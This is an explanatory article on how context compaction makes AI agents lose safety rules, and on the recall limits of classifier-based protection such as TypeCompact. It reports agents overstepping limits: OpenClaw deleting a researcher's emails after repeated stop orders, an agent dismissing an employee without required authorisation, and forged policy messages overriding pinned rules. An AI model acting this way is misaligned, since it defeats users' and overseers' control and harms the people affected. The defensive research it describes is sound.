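# Safety guarantees that depend on a classifier: recall, missed items and what can be done about them

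## Background: why agents lose safety rules, and how a classifier is meant to keep them

A safety guarantee that depends on a classifier covers every item the classifier has marked as critical to safety, but not the items it misses. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. The main example comes from the memory of AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, reading files, calling software tools and acting on the results. People give agents rules, such as never to send email outside the company, but these rules can be lost when the software around the model shortens the agent's working text during a long task.

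Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described such a loss in February 2026. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to her email, to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted and archived hundreds of messages without asking. Willison (2026) reproduces a screenshot in which she wrote to it every minute from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the deletions continued. She then ran to the computer and killed the processes. In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explains that the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

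No published investigation confirms this. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's configuration files, and she told another user that she might have missed some. The loss of an older instruction also does not by itself explain why the agent continued after several new orders to stop. Its later reply, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", is weak evidence that it had retained the rule, because Yue's question had just restated it.

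### How compaction works

A language model works only from what it absorbed in training and the text it receives with each call. The context window is the maximum length of that text, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text includes the user's instructions, the model's own earlier messages and every file, web page or email that the agent opens. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested current models with windows of between 400,000 and about a million tokens. Agents can fill even windows of this size within hours.

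The software that runs the model therefore works within a token budget, which may be the whole window or a smaller figure chosen to save money. Compaction means shortening an agent's working text to fit this budget, by summary or deletion. According to Salle and colleagues, most coding agents start compaction when the text reaches 90–95% of the window. The software has the model summarize the work so far, then replaces the history with that summary. Some systems instead delete the oldest messages or clear the output of old tool calls.

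Summaries tend to preserve what the agent needs for its next step. A constraint is an item in an agent's memory that bounds what the agent may do, and losing it can make an action unsafe. Salle and colleagues suggest that summaries omit constraints because the model can continue the task without them, though it may not continue correctly. Constraints can also be harder to recover than other information. An agent can reread a half-written program from disk if a summary omits its state, but a rule that someone typed into the chat may exist nowhere else. OpenClaw keeps a file, MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction, but Yue's instruction was only in the chat, as Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out.

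### What agents do after a rule disappears

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether compaction changes an agent's behaviour. Each simulated session began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that the rule forbade, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program then checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models under seven conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

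No model broke the rule while it was fully visible. After a single compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes overall. GLM-5.1 never broke it and Gemini-3.5-flash broke it 4% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke it 59% of the time. Models that never received a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so one compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

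Chen also had a separate language model judge whether the rule was still present after compaction. The agents committed no violations in the 90 episodes where the rule survived, but did so in 38% of the 315 where it was lost. That comparison covers only five of the seven models and mixes ordinary compaction with sessions in which an attacker planted text to push the rule out, so 38% is not an estimate for everyday use. Because the comparison shows only a correlation, Chen ran a smaller experiment on GLM-5.1 to test whether losing the rule caused the violations. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. It also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to have caused the failures.

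Another simulation gave a similar result. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared agents whose summaries kept the constraints with agents whose summaries left them out. The first group took no unauthorised actions, while the second took them in 87% of runs. They removed the constraints on purpose, so the figure measures the effect of losing constraints, not how often they are lost. In their wider set of experiments, agents did no damage where the environment gave them no way to carry out a forbidden action.

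In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations of house policies, such as a spending limit of 100 dollars or a ban on outside email, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, rose by 6 points, since training already makes models refuse many such requests. The effect also depended on where the rule appeared. Compaction did no harm when the rule was in the system message, which contains the operator's opening instructions and which many frameworks leave untouched. When the same rule appeared as a user instruction, a memory entry or a tool output, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 points respectively.

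How often an agent broke the rules also depended heavily on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke them in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries, and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. As Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. Chen deliberately chose tight limits, and an agent with more room should lose fewer rules.

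### How many rules survive

Chen's sessions each contained one rule. Real agents often have dozens, in files of standing instructions that developers write. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, took 20 such configurations from public code repositories and counted the rules that remained after compaction. One compactor was the /compact prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Sonnet 4.6. With a target of half the original length, it kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five.

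The prompt had told the model to keep every safety rule verbatim. The other language models that Zerhoudi and colleagues tested did no better when given the same instruction. The larger Opus 4.7 kept fewer rules at half length than the small gpt-5.4-nano.

| Compactor | Rules kept at half length | At a quarter | At a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with /compact | 53% | 39% | 24% |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 52% | 26% | 14% |
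| gpt-5.4-mini | 48% | 29% | 16% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 26% | 17% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 21% | 8% | 1% |

LLMLingua-2, a compression program that deletes individual tokens, can remove a "never" along with the filler around it. Cruder methods did about as well as the language models. On a larger sample of 50 configurations, keeping the most recent half of the text preserved 58% of the rules, and keeping the first half preserved 50%.

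Nearly all the rules can fit in half the length, despite these losses. Zerhoudi and colleagues also rebuilt an existing memory system that ranks items by a single measure of usefulness. Their version kept 99% of the rules at half length and 43% at a tenth.

Zerhoudi and colleagues cut every output to the exact budget before scoring it, which raised the count of lost rules because any rule a model had written beyond the limit scored as lost. Their automatic test lowered the count because it looked for a rule's key words and could pass a rule that had lost an important qualifier. In a checked sample, human annotators judged 28% of the rules that passed to be weakened, mostly at the strongest compression.

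### Evidence from longer and more realistic work

By contrast, Salle and colleagues found that changing when compaction starts often had little effect on performance. They ran agents on three demanding benchmarks, in which the agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild software from scratch or train small language models, and started compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to be informative. Early compaction did hurt the performance of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, on one benchmark. Its score for reproducing papers was about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later, and 0.38 when it started at 160,000. Salle and colleagues argue that compaction does less harm on benchmarks of this kind because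 the goal is fixed and the agent can reread much of its progress from disk.

The rules fared worse. The first message in the software-building benchmark contains three: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. A language model checked each summary for all three. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the summarisation prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, while those by Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Because models differed so much, some of the decline over time may reflect which models compacted most often and so produced most of the late summaries. But once a summary omits a rule, there is no obvious way for the next summary to recover it.

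Salle and colleagues did not find that these losses led to cheating, which began before the first compaction in their runs. They raise the possibility that cheating caused the losses, since an agent already taking a forbidden shortcut has little reason to restate the rule against it.

They also examined 44 coding sessions between real users and agents, from which a language model extracted 269 user constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge. That is well above the 53% in Zerhoudi and colleagues' test, but Salle and colleagues counted almost anything a user had asked for as a constraint. Over a third of the 269 were descriptions of features to build. Summaries dropped only 6% of those, compared with 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. Yue's request to wait for approval is the kind of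 instruction that summaries dropped more often.

The rate of loss evidently varies with the model, the length of the summary and the kind of rule, so no single percentage describes agents in general. Language models still dropped rules when asked to preserve them in summaries, both in Zerhoudi and colleagues' test and in Salle and colleagues' benchmark runs.

### Marking the rules before compaction

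Zerhoudi and colleagues propose using a classifier to decide, before compaction, whether each item in the agent's memory is a constraint. The software then keeps the flagged items word for word and shortens the rest.

The classifier flags an item when it classifies that item as a constraint. Flagging an item that is not a constraint wastes tokens on text that could have been shortened. Failing to flag a true constraint is called a miss, or false negative, and it means a safety rule can be lost in the ways described above.

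Zerhoudi and colleagues had two people label 2,000 items from agent configurations and compared a classifier with those labels. Constraints made up 12.3% of the items. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraint** | 214 | 32 (misses) |
| **Not a constraint** | 21 | 1,733 |

Recall is the share of true constraints that the classifier flags, here 214 of 246 (87%). The miss rate is one minus recall, or 13%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true constraints, here 214 of 235 (91%). Overall accuracy is a poor guide to safety because constraints are scarce. This classifier labels 97% of all items correctly while missing 13% of the constraints, and a classifier that flagged nothing would still label 88% of items correctly. Every missed constraint is in the unflagged pool, the 1,765 items that the classifier did not flag,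 and about one in 55 of those items is a missed constraint.

Many classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score is at or above a threshold. Zerhoudi and colleagues' preferred classifier, for instance, estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much more likely an unsafe action would become if the item were gone, and its threshold is 0.5. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so recall rises or stays the same, while precision usually falls.

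The word "recall" has a second meaning in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the first. Zerhoudi and colleagues define a compactor's "constraint recall" as the share of classifier-labelled constraints that survive compaction. A compactor can score 100% while the agent loses every constraint the classifier missed, because the measure leaves those out.

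## What the guarantee promises, and how misses pass through it

Zerhoudi and colleagues propose TypeCompact, a compaction algorithm that takes a token budget and the items in an agent's memory. It returns either a shorter memory that fits the budget or the warning UNSAFE. The classifier labels each item once, when the software first indexes it. The algorithm then follows fixed steps and makes no further calls to a language model.

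### How TypeCompact works

The classifier gives every item one of five types, which differ in how much change they can tolerate.

| Type | Example | What compaction may do |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint: a rule that bounds what the agent may do | Never prescribe contraindicated drugs | Nothing |
| Procedure: instructions for a task | Run the tests before merging | Reword it, if it still runs the same way |
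| Belief: a statement the agent treats as true | The server uses HTTPS | Reword it with little change in meaning |
| Preference: a soft guideline | Indent with two spaces | Summarize or merge it |
| Episodic item: a past event | Rewrote the login code yesterday | Discard it |

Constraints and procedures go into the hard lane, where items stay word for word. The other three types go into the soft lane, where the software may paraphrase, merge or drop them. TypeCompact shortens beliefs and preferences and replaces episodic items with brief placeholders.

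Cruz (2025), in *Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models*, had introduced these three levels of detail (full text, summary and placeholder) for chatbot conversations. In that system a small language model marks each message as critical, relevant or trivial, and critical messages qualify for full text. If a critical message does not fit, however, the system falls back to a summary and then to a placeholder. TypeCompact instead refuses to produce a memory when the protected items do not fit. It proceeds as follows:

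1. The classifier estimates the probability that an item is a constraint. The software multiplies this by a weight for the item's source, from 1.5 for the system message down to 0.6 for retrieved documents. If the result reaches the threshold, the software flags the item and puts it in the hard lane. It does the same when the classifier abstains because its confidence is too low.
2. For each item it has flagged, the software records a guard, which is a short form of the rule consisting of its negation and the phrase it applies to.
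3. Items that score high enough as procedures join the hard lane without a guard. Everything else goes to the soft lane.
4. The software removes duplicates and adds up the length of the hard lane. This total is the minimum safe budget. If it exceeds the actual budget, the algorithm returns UNSAFE and stops.
5. Otherwise, the software divides the remaining tokens among the items in the soft lane.
6. A verifier searches the finished memory for every guard. If one is absent, the software restores the original rule where there is room, and returns UNSAFE where there is not.

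The source weights affect which rules get protection. With a threshold of 0.5, an item from the system message needs a probability of 0.33 to be flagged, while an item from a retrieved document needs 0.83. Text from outside the organisation deserves some distrust, since anyone could have written it. But organisations also keep real rules in documents, and the weights make those rules easier to miss.

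After an UNSAFE result, the operator can enlarge the budget, accept the loss of some rules or split the memory into parts. Procedures strongly affect how often an UNSAFE result occurs, because they share the hard lane with constraints and outnumber them. The 50 agent configurations in Zerhoudi and colleagues' main compaction test contained 622 constraints and 2,257 procedures.

When compressing to half the original length in that test, TypeCompact never returned UNSAFE, and the verifier restored a rule 27 times. The verifier mattered more in the rare configurations where constraints and procedures made up over 40% of the text. In those, TypeCompact returned UNSAFE in 28% of cases and kept every flagged constraint in the rest. When Zerhoudi and colleagues removed the verifier, the same configurations still appeared to score 100%, although TypeCompact had dropped an average of 57% of the constraints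 it should have kept.

### What the guarantee covers

Zerhoudi and colleagues call a budget feasible if it is at least as large as the minimum safe budget. They guarantee that every constraint the classifier has flagged survives compaction if the budget is feasible. This is true almost by construction, since software that copies each flagged item unchanged can lose one only by running out of room.

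A missed constraint gets none of this protection. Suppose an agent's memory contains the line "Patient is allergic to penicillin" and the classifier labels it a belief. The line goes to the soft lane, where the software may shorten it to a vague note about allergies or remove it. The software has recorded no guard for the line, so the verifier does not check for it. The verifier finds every guard on its list and passes the memory as safe.

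The budget check fails in the same way. The software calculates the minimum safe budget from the classifier's labels, so each constraint wrongly placed in the soft lane makes the total slightly too small. The check can return UNSAFE when the flagged items do not fit, but it cannot detect constraints the classifier missed. To find those, a person or another program would have to recheck the unflagged pool.

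A miss endangers the rule only when the classifier labels a constraint as a belief, a preference or an episodic item. A constraint mistaken for a procedure still enters the hard lane and stays word for word, though without a guard.

The other two parts of Zerhoudi and colleagues' framework use the same labels. TypeDecompose splits a memory that is too large to compact safely and copies each flagged constraint into every part that contains something the constraint applies to. TypeRetrieve searches externally stored memory, returning the flagged constraints for the topic first and then filling the remaining places by relevance. Neither gives special treatment to an unflagged constraint. In the retrieval test, TypeRetrieve returned all the relevant flagged constraints when it could return 50 items. The classifier had flagged 22 of the 33 passages in a retailer's customer-service policy as constraints,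 while a simpler classifier based on word patterns flagged three. With the simpler classifier's labels, a system could have scored 100% by returning only those three.

### What 100% preservation means

TypeCompact's published score of 1.00 at half length counts only the constraints that the classifier flagged. Multiplying this score by recall gives the share of all true constraints that survived because they were protected. The table does this with a recall of 0.93, the figure Zerhoudi and colleagues give for SafetyMargin, their preferred classifier.

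| Length after compaction | Flagged constraints that survived | Share of all true constraints, at a recall of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 93% |
| A quarter | 95% | 88% |
| A tenth | 80% | 74% |

These are estimates because they combine a recall figure from one test with survival figures from another. Some missed constraints will also survive in the soft lane, so the true totals should be somewhat higher.

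The published scores also come from the automatic key-word test. Checking a sample with human annotators lowered TypeCompact's score but widened its lead over the simpler methods. The share of items counted as preserved fell from 91% to 86% for TypeCompact, from 65% to 50% for keeping the most recent text, and from 64% to 41% for keeping the earliest text.

### How many rules an agent can expect to lose

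Suppose an agent's memory has 1,000 items of equal length, of which 123 are constraints, the same share that Zerhoudi and colleagues' annotators found in real configurations. The classifier flags 114 of the constraints and misses nine, for a recall of about 0.93. It also flags 34 items that are not constraints.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constraint** | 114 | 9 | 123 |
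| **Not a constraint** | 34 | 843 | 877 |
| **Total** | 148 | 852 | 1,000 |

For simplicity, the hard lane here contains only the 148 flagged items, so all nine misses go to the soft lane. A budget of half the original length has room for 500 items, so all the flagged items fit, and the guarantee holds for the 114 constraints among them.

The expected loss depends on three quantities. R is recall, s is the chance that an item in the soft lane survives one round of compaction with its meaning intact, and k is the number of rounds. The classifier labels each item only once, so the same share of constraints, 1 − R, remains unprotected in every round. The chance that one of them survives all k rounds is s multiplied by itself k times, or sᵏ. The chance that it does not is 1 − sᵏ. The expected share of all constraints lost is therefore:

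**(1 − R)(1 − sᵏ)**

A value of 0.5 for s is reasonable at half length, because TypeCompact kept 50% of beliefs and 51% of preferences in Zerhoudi and colleagues' test. Applied to the example, the formula gives these results:

| Rounds of compaction | Expected number of constraints lost | Share of the 123 that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 96.3% |
| 2 | 6.8 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 7.9 | 93.6% |
| 5 | 8.7 | 92.9% |

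Over many rounds, the share of constraints that survives falls towards R. Better summaries slow this decline but don't change its limit, and only higher recall reduces the number of constraints at risk. If soft-lane items had a 90% chance of surviving each round, the agent would lose 3.7 constraints on average after five rounds and 7.9 after twenty.

The formula assumes that s is the same for every rule and in every round, but existing results suggest that it is not. In the software-building runs that Salle and colleagues studied, about one of three rules was missing after the first summary. If two thirds had survived each round, fewer than 2% would have remained after ten rounds, but about a third did. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' test of /compact, a constant survival rate of 53% would have left 4% of rules after five rounds, but 10% remained. One likely reason is that some rules are easier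 to lose than others, so those that survive the first summary tend to be the ones that are harder to lose. If so, the formula overstates later losses, but nine is still the maximum in the example.

Early losses could also be larger than those in the table. Salle and colleagues cite a benchmark in which user constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived compaction about 17% of the time. At that rate, an agent would lose an average of 7.5 of the nine missed constraints in the first round.

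Facts mentioned in passing can disappear almost completely. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a different form of compression, which deletes part of a model's stored calculations about earlier text instead of rewriting the text. They built 100 simulated conversations in which a user mentioned details such as a drug allergy or a medication among everyday requests. With a fifth of the stored calculations left, the assistant recalled these details at most 1% of the time, compared with 97% when it kept everything. In 99% of the failures, the assistant asked the user for the information again instead of inventing an answer. A user can supply the missing detail, but an agent working alone may have nobody to ask.

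### The chance that no rule is missed

A recall of 0.93 means that the classifier flags 93% of constraints overall, but an operator usually wants to know whether it found every constraint for a particular agent. If the classifier has the same chance R of flagging each constraint, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags all n of them is Rⁿ.

The configurations in Zerhoudi and colleagues' compaction test had about 12 constraints each. A classifier with a recall of 0.93 has a 42% chance of flagging all the constraints if there are 12, and a 48% chance if there are 10. For the example memory with 123 constraints, the chance is about one in 7,500. To have a 95% chance of flagging all 12, a classifier would need a recall of about 0.996, which means missing roughly one constraint in 230.

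Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The rules in one file often have the same author and style, so a classifier that misses one may miss others in that file. The misses would then fall in fewer files, leaving more files with none. In the extreme case, where the classifier flags either every rule in a file or none, 93% of files would be complete and the other 7% would have no protection. For files of 12 rules, partial clustering should therefore leave between 42% and 93% of files complete.

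### What happened in a medical test

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how misses affect an agent's decisions. They built SafetyMed, a set of 200 medical scenarios, by combining questions from a medical exam dataset with warnings from US drug labels. In each scenario the agent had to refuse or proceed, and only one choice was correct. They ran the scenarios with the full policy and with three compacted versions.

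| Version of the policy | Correct decisions | Critical rule preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 96.5% | 100% |
| TypeCompact with SafetyMargin | 97.0% | 95.5% |
| Hierarchical truncation | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Summary by Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 81.0% |

TypeCompact clearly preserved more rules than the Sonnet summary, and the agent made more correct decisions with TypeCompact. But TypeCompact did no better than hierarchical truncation, which keeps the beginning of the text and cuts the rest. Truncation led to two more correct decisions and preserved four fewer rules, and neither difference was statistically significant. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that on all three of their behavioural benchmarks, TypeCompact beat the compactor a real system would use. They count Sonnet as that compactor for SafetyMed and truncation for the other two.

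Truncation had kept only half the constraints in the configurations from public code repositories. Its much better result here probably depends on where the warnings appeared or how much of the policy fitted the budget. Truncation needs no classifier, but because it keeps only the start of a document, it preserves a rule only if the rule is near the top.

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 4.5-point gap between TypeCompact and the full policy to nine rules that SafetyMargin missed, and connect it to the classifier's 7% miss rate. But nine misses in 200 scenarios is a rate of 4.5%. If each scenario has one critical rule, a 7% miss rate would produce about 14 misses. The difference could be due to chance, since nine misses would not be unusual when 14 are expected. Alternatively, the classifier may have missed more than nine rules, some of which survived in the soft lane. With 14 misses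 and a soft-lane survival rate of 36%, the loss formula also gives nine.

The number of correct decisions did not closely follow the number of preserved rules. The agent made seven wrong decisions even with the full policy. With the Sonnet summary it made only 15, although the summary had lost 38 critical rules, so it decided correctly in at least 23 scenarios where the rule was missing. Models may have learned many drug warnings in training, which would fit Chen's finding that they kept following general safety norms after compaction. A medical benchmark may therefore understate the harm from losing a rule that exists only in one organisation's files.

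Zerhoudi and colleagues also used τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. On retail tasks, agents succeeded 37.7% of the time with TypeCompact, 29.2% with truncation and 28.6% with the full policy. TypeCompact kept 1,136 tokens of the policy and truncation kept 669, so the extra text may explain part of TypeCompact's lead. On airline tasks, TypeCompact's version was slightly shorter than the truncated one, yet agents succeeded 26.5% of the time with it and 15.4% with truncation. They succeeded 34.2% of the time with the full policy, but the difference from TypeCompact was not statistically significant.

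### Why recall is not the only condition

Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the guarantee "rests entirely" on the classifier's recall. This is correct for the guarantee as they define it, which covers compaction under a feasible budget. But whether an agent will follow its rules depends on more than recall, because a rule can fail to protect anyone even after the classifier has flagged it.

Constraints can be lost when the budget is too small. TypeCompact kept 95% of flagged constraints at a quarter of the original length and 80% at a tenth. The guarantee does not apply once the hard lane exceeds the budget, so these losses do not contradict it. But a perfect classifier would not have prevented them, and an operator who ignores an UNSAFE result to keep an agent running would face the same problem.

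The software can also be wrong about where a rule applies. TypeDecompose copies a constraint only into the parts of the memory that fall within its scope. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the example of a rule against changing the structure of a production database without a migration file. The rule appears in the section on databases, but applies wherever the agent works with a database. In their experiment, the software treated a constraint as applying everywhere only if it came from a section with a title such as "Rules" or "Safety", so it would not copy the database rule into the part of the memory about deployment. TypeDecompose had no scope violations in the experiment, but Zerhoudi and colleagues counted violations using the same section titles, so the test could not detect this error.

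Some items become constraints only in a particular situation. A note that a test server shares its database with the live service is background information until someone asks the agent to erase the test server. Because the classifier labels items only once, a correct label can become wrong later. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that such items would need a classifier that runs during the session.

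The agent may also break a rule that is still visible to it. No model did so in Chen's tests when the rule was fully visible, but models often did in other tests. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 openly available models tasks in simulated workplaces that the agent could finish only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule 32.2% of the time when it was in an internal document, and 4.7% of the time when the user stated the same rule in the request. Instructions to keep working until the task was complete raised these figures to 43.6% and 8.5%.

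The models had nearly always seen the document rules they broke. In the runs with instructions to keep working, the rule had appeared before the agent first used a work tool in 98.3% of these violations. Lee and colleagues also had a language model examine a sample of 98 violations, and it found that the agent had written down the rule before acting in 87. The share of runs with instructions to keep working in which a model broke document rules ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

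Agents give user instructions much more weight than documents, so compaction could weaken a user's rule even if it preserves the exact words. This might happen if the software moves the rule to a memory file. A test that only checks the wording would not detect the change.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour with longer policies. Agents did office work governed by handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, which they could read in full. The best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of trials. A trial failed if the agent missed any one of about 13 requirements, many of them ordinary parts of the job, so the failure rate is not a rate of safety violations. But some failures were serious. One handbook allowed the agent to begin a dismissal only with written authorisation from one of two named people. In one trial, GPT-5.5 searched for the authorisation, noted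 that there was none and carried out the dismissal anyway.

Chen's proposed fix, Constraint Pinning, has the same limits as TypeCompact. The software extracts the rules into a protected store and puts them back into the agent's text word for word after each compaction. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in all seven models. But each session contained one explicit rule, and Chen notes that the method works only for rules that the software can extract and quote. It does not cover constraints that a person would have to infer.

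Chen also found that a forged operator message could defeat a pinned rule. In a separate test on three models, a recent message saying that a new policy had replaced the pinned one raised violations from 0% to 17%. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rule reduced violations only to 10%. The rule was still there word for word, but the models could not reliably tell a real policy change from a forged one.

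## How recall is measured, and where classifiers miss

SafetyMargin's recall of 0.93 was measured on 200 sentences that Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote, not on a sample of real agent memories. It is also an average over four kinds of sentence, which can hide large differences between them. The language model gpt-5.4-mini averaged 0.91 but missed 38% of the rules phrased as statements of fact.

### What SafetyMargin estimates

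For an item i in a memory K, Zerhoudi and colleagues define the quantity that SafetyMargin estimates as:

**margin(i) = maxₐ [P(unsafe | a, K without i) − P(unsafe | a, K)]**

Here, *a* is an action the agent might take. The first probability is the chance that the action is unsafe when the item is missing, and the second is the chance that it is unsafe when the item is present. Because the formula takes the maximum over all actions, one dangerous action is enough to make an item a constraint.

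An order for antibiotics might have a 2% chance of being unsafe with the line "Patient is allergic to penicillin" in memory, and a 60% chance without it. The margin is 0.58, above the threshold of 0.5, so the software flags the line. A note that the patient prefers morning appointments doesn't make any action much safer, so its margin is close to zero.

In practice, the software gets the score from a single call to gpt-5.4-mini instead of calculating these probabilities. The definition still has two possible weaknesses. First, if a memory contains the same rule twice, removing one copy changes nothing, so neither copy counts as a constraint. Both copies could go to the soft lane, since TypeCompact removes duplicates only from the hard lane. Second, the formula considers only a set of actions chosen for each domain, so a rule about any other action could score too low. The model may not apply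 the definition this literally, but a test with repeated rules would be easy to run.

### Why phrasing matters

The classifiers that need less computation depend much more on grammar. The simplest uses regular expressions (regex), which are patterns for matching text, to find words such as "never" and "must not", capitalised markers such as "CRITICAL", and words such as "always" next to a modal verb. Another uses an encoder, a model that converts text into numbers, to compare each item with ten labelled examples of each type.

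Zerhoudi and colleagues also built a cascade, which starts with the method that needs the least computation. Items that match no pattern go to the encoder, and if the encoder's confidence is below 0.55, they go on to gpt-5.4-mini. The simplest option with a language model uses gpt-5.4-mini to sort every item into one of the five types.

"Patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "never" or "must", and it has the same grammar as "The server uses HTTPS", which is a belief. The allergy statement is a constraint only because of what a doctor or an agent might do if they didn't know about the allergy.

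To measure this effect, Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms each. A rule about penicillin could be imperative ("Never give this patient penicillin"), declarative ("The patient is allergic to penicillin"), conditional ("If the patient needs an antibiotic, avoid penicillin") or passive ("Penicillin must not be given to this patient"). Regex found none of the declarative versions, the cascade found 52%, gpt-5.4-mini found 62% and SafetyMargin found 90%.

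The cascade did worse than gpt-5.4-mini alone, even though it includes that model. The encoder probably classified some declarative rules as beliefs with enough confidence that the cascade never passed them to gpt-5.4-mini.

On the other three forms, the cascade and gpt-5.4-mini found every rule, while SafetyMargin scored 4 to 10 points lower. The best choice therefore depends on how people phrase rules in practice. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 564 safety sentences from the labels of 30 US drugs and 36 clauses from contracts. Declarative sentences made up 49.8% of the first group and 61.1% of the second. Weighting the test results by these shares gives the following estimates:

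| Classifier | Declarative | Average of the other three forms | All four forms equally | Drug-label mix | Contract mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyMargin | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Cascade | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

SafetyMargin's recall hardly changes with the mix of declarative and imperative rules, but gpt-5.4-mini's falls by 10 points on drug labels and 14 on contracts. By the same calculation, SafetyMargin finds more rules than gpt-5.4-mini only when more than about 18% of the rules are declarative. The rules in coding agents' configurations are mostly imperative, so gpt-5.4-mini may do better there. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that declarative phrasing is the norm in clinical, legal and financial safety text, but they sampled no financial text and only 36 legal clauses.

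All 200 sentences in the phrasing test were constraints, so a classifier that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test measures how many constraints a classifier finds, but not how many harmless items it would flag in a real memory.

### The test on real configurations

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared other classifiers on 200 items from real agent configurations. They published recall and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but not the underlying counts. Every recall figure is a multiple of 1/30 after rounding, which suggests that the set contained 30 constraints. The released data would settle this. If the number is correct, the published scores imply these counts:

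| Classifier | Recall | Constraints found, out of 30 | Other items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.93 | 28 | 18 |
| Cascade | 0.93 | 28 | 12 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.87 | 26 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.87 | 26 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 25 | 10 |
| MiniLM, a small trained model | 0.77 | 23 | 22 or 23 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.73 | 22 | 3 |
| Regex and encoder | 0.70 | 21 | 16 |
| Regex | 0.60 | 18 | 9 |
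| Encoder | 0.27 | 8 | 12 |

A version of the cascade that abstains on doubtful items had a recall of 0.90.

Larger models did not find more constraints. Opus 4.7 was the largest of the three lowest-scoring Anthropic and OpenAI models, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say it scored low because its reasoning did not fit the one-word format the test required. Its score is therefore a poor guide to how well it recognizes constraints.

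The published table has no row for SafetyMargin. Zerhoudi and colleagues report only that other classifiers had a better trade-off between cost and recall on this set, because most of the set's text was imperative. The 0.93 for the cascade and gpt-5.4-nano is therefore a separate result from SafetyMargin's 0.93.

### How much a small test can show

A classifier that finds 28 of 30 constraints has a measured recall of 0.93, but its true recall could be much higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the result reasonably well. The exact binomial interval starts at the recall p for which the chance of finding at least 28 of the 30 is only 2.5%:

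**435p²⁸(1 − p)² + 30p²⁹(1 − p) + p³⁰ = 0.025**

The three terms are the chances of finding exactly 28, 29 and 30. The solution, about 0.78, is the lower end of the interval. The upper end, about 0.99, is the recall at which the chance of finding 28 or fewer is 2.5%.

If errors are independent, a classifier with a recall of 0.78 has a 5% chance of flagging all 12 constraints in a configuration, while one with a recall of 0.99 has about a 90% chance.

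Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate a standard error of 3 to 5 points for the figures in their comparison. That is about right for scores based on all 200 items, but recall is calculated from only the 30 constraints. Its standard error is 4.6 points at a recall of 0.93 and 8.9 points at 0.60. The test is therefore large enough to distinguish the cascade from regex, but not from gpt-5.4-mini.

The recall of 0.87 from the 2,000 human-labelled items is more precise, with an interval of about 0.82 to 0.91. It is for a different classifier, which Zerhoudi and colleagues trained on features such as grammatical mood, key words and meaning. They do not say whether they kept the training and test items separate. If they did not, recall on new text is probably lower.

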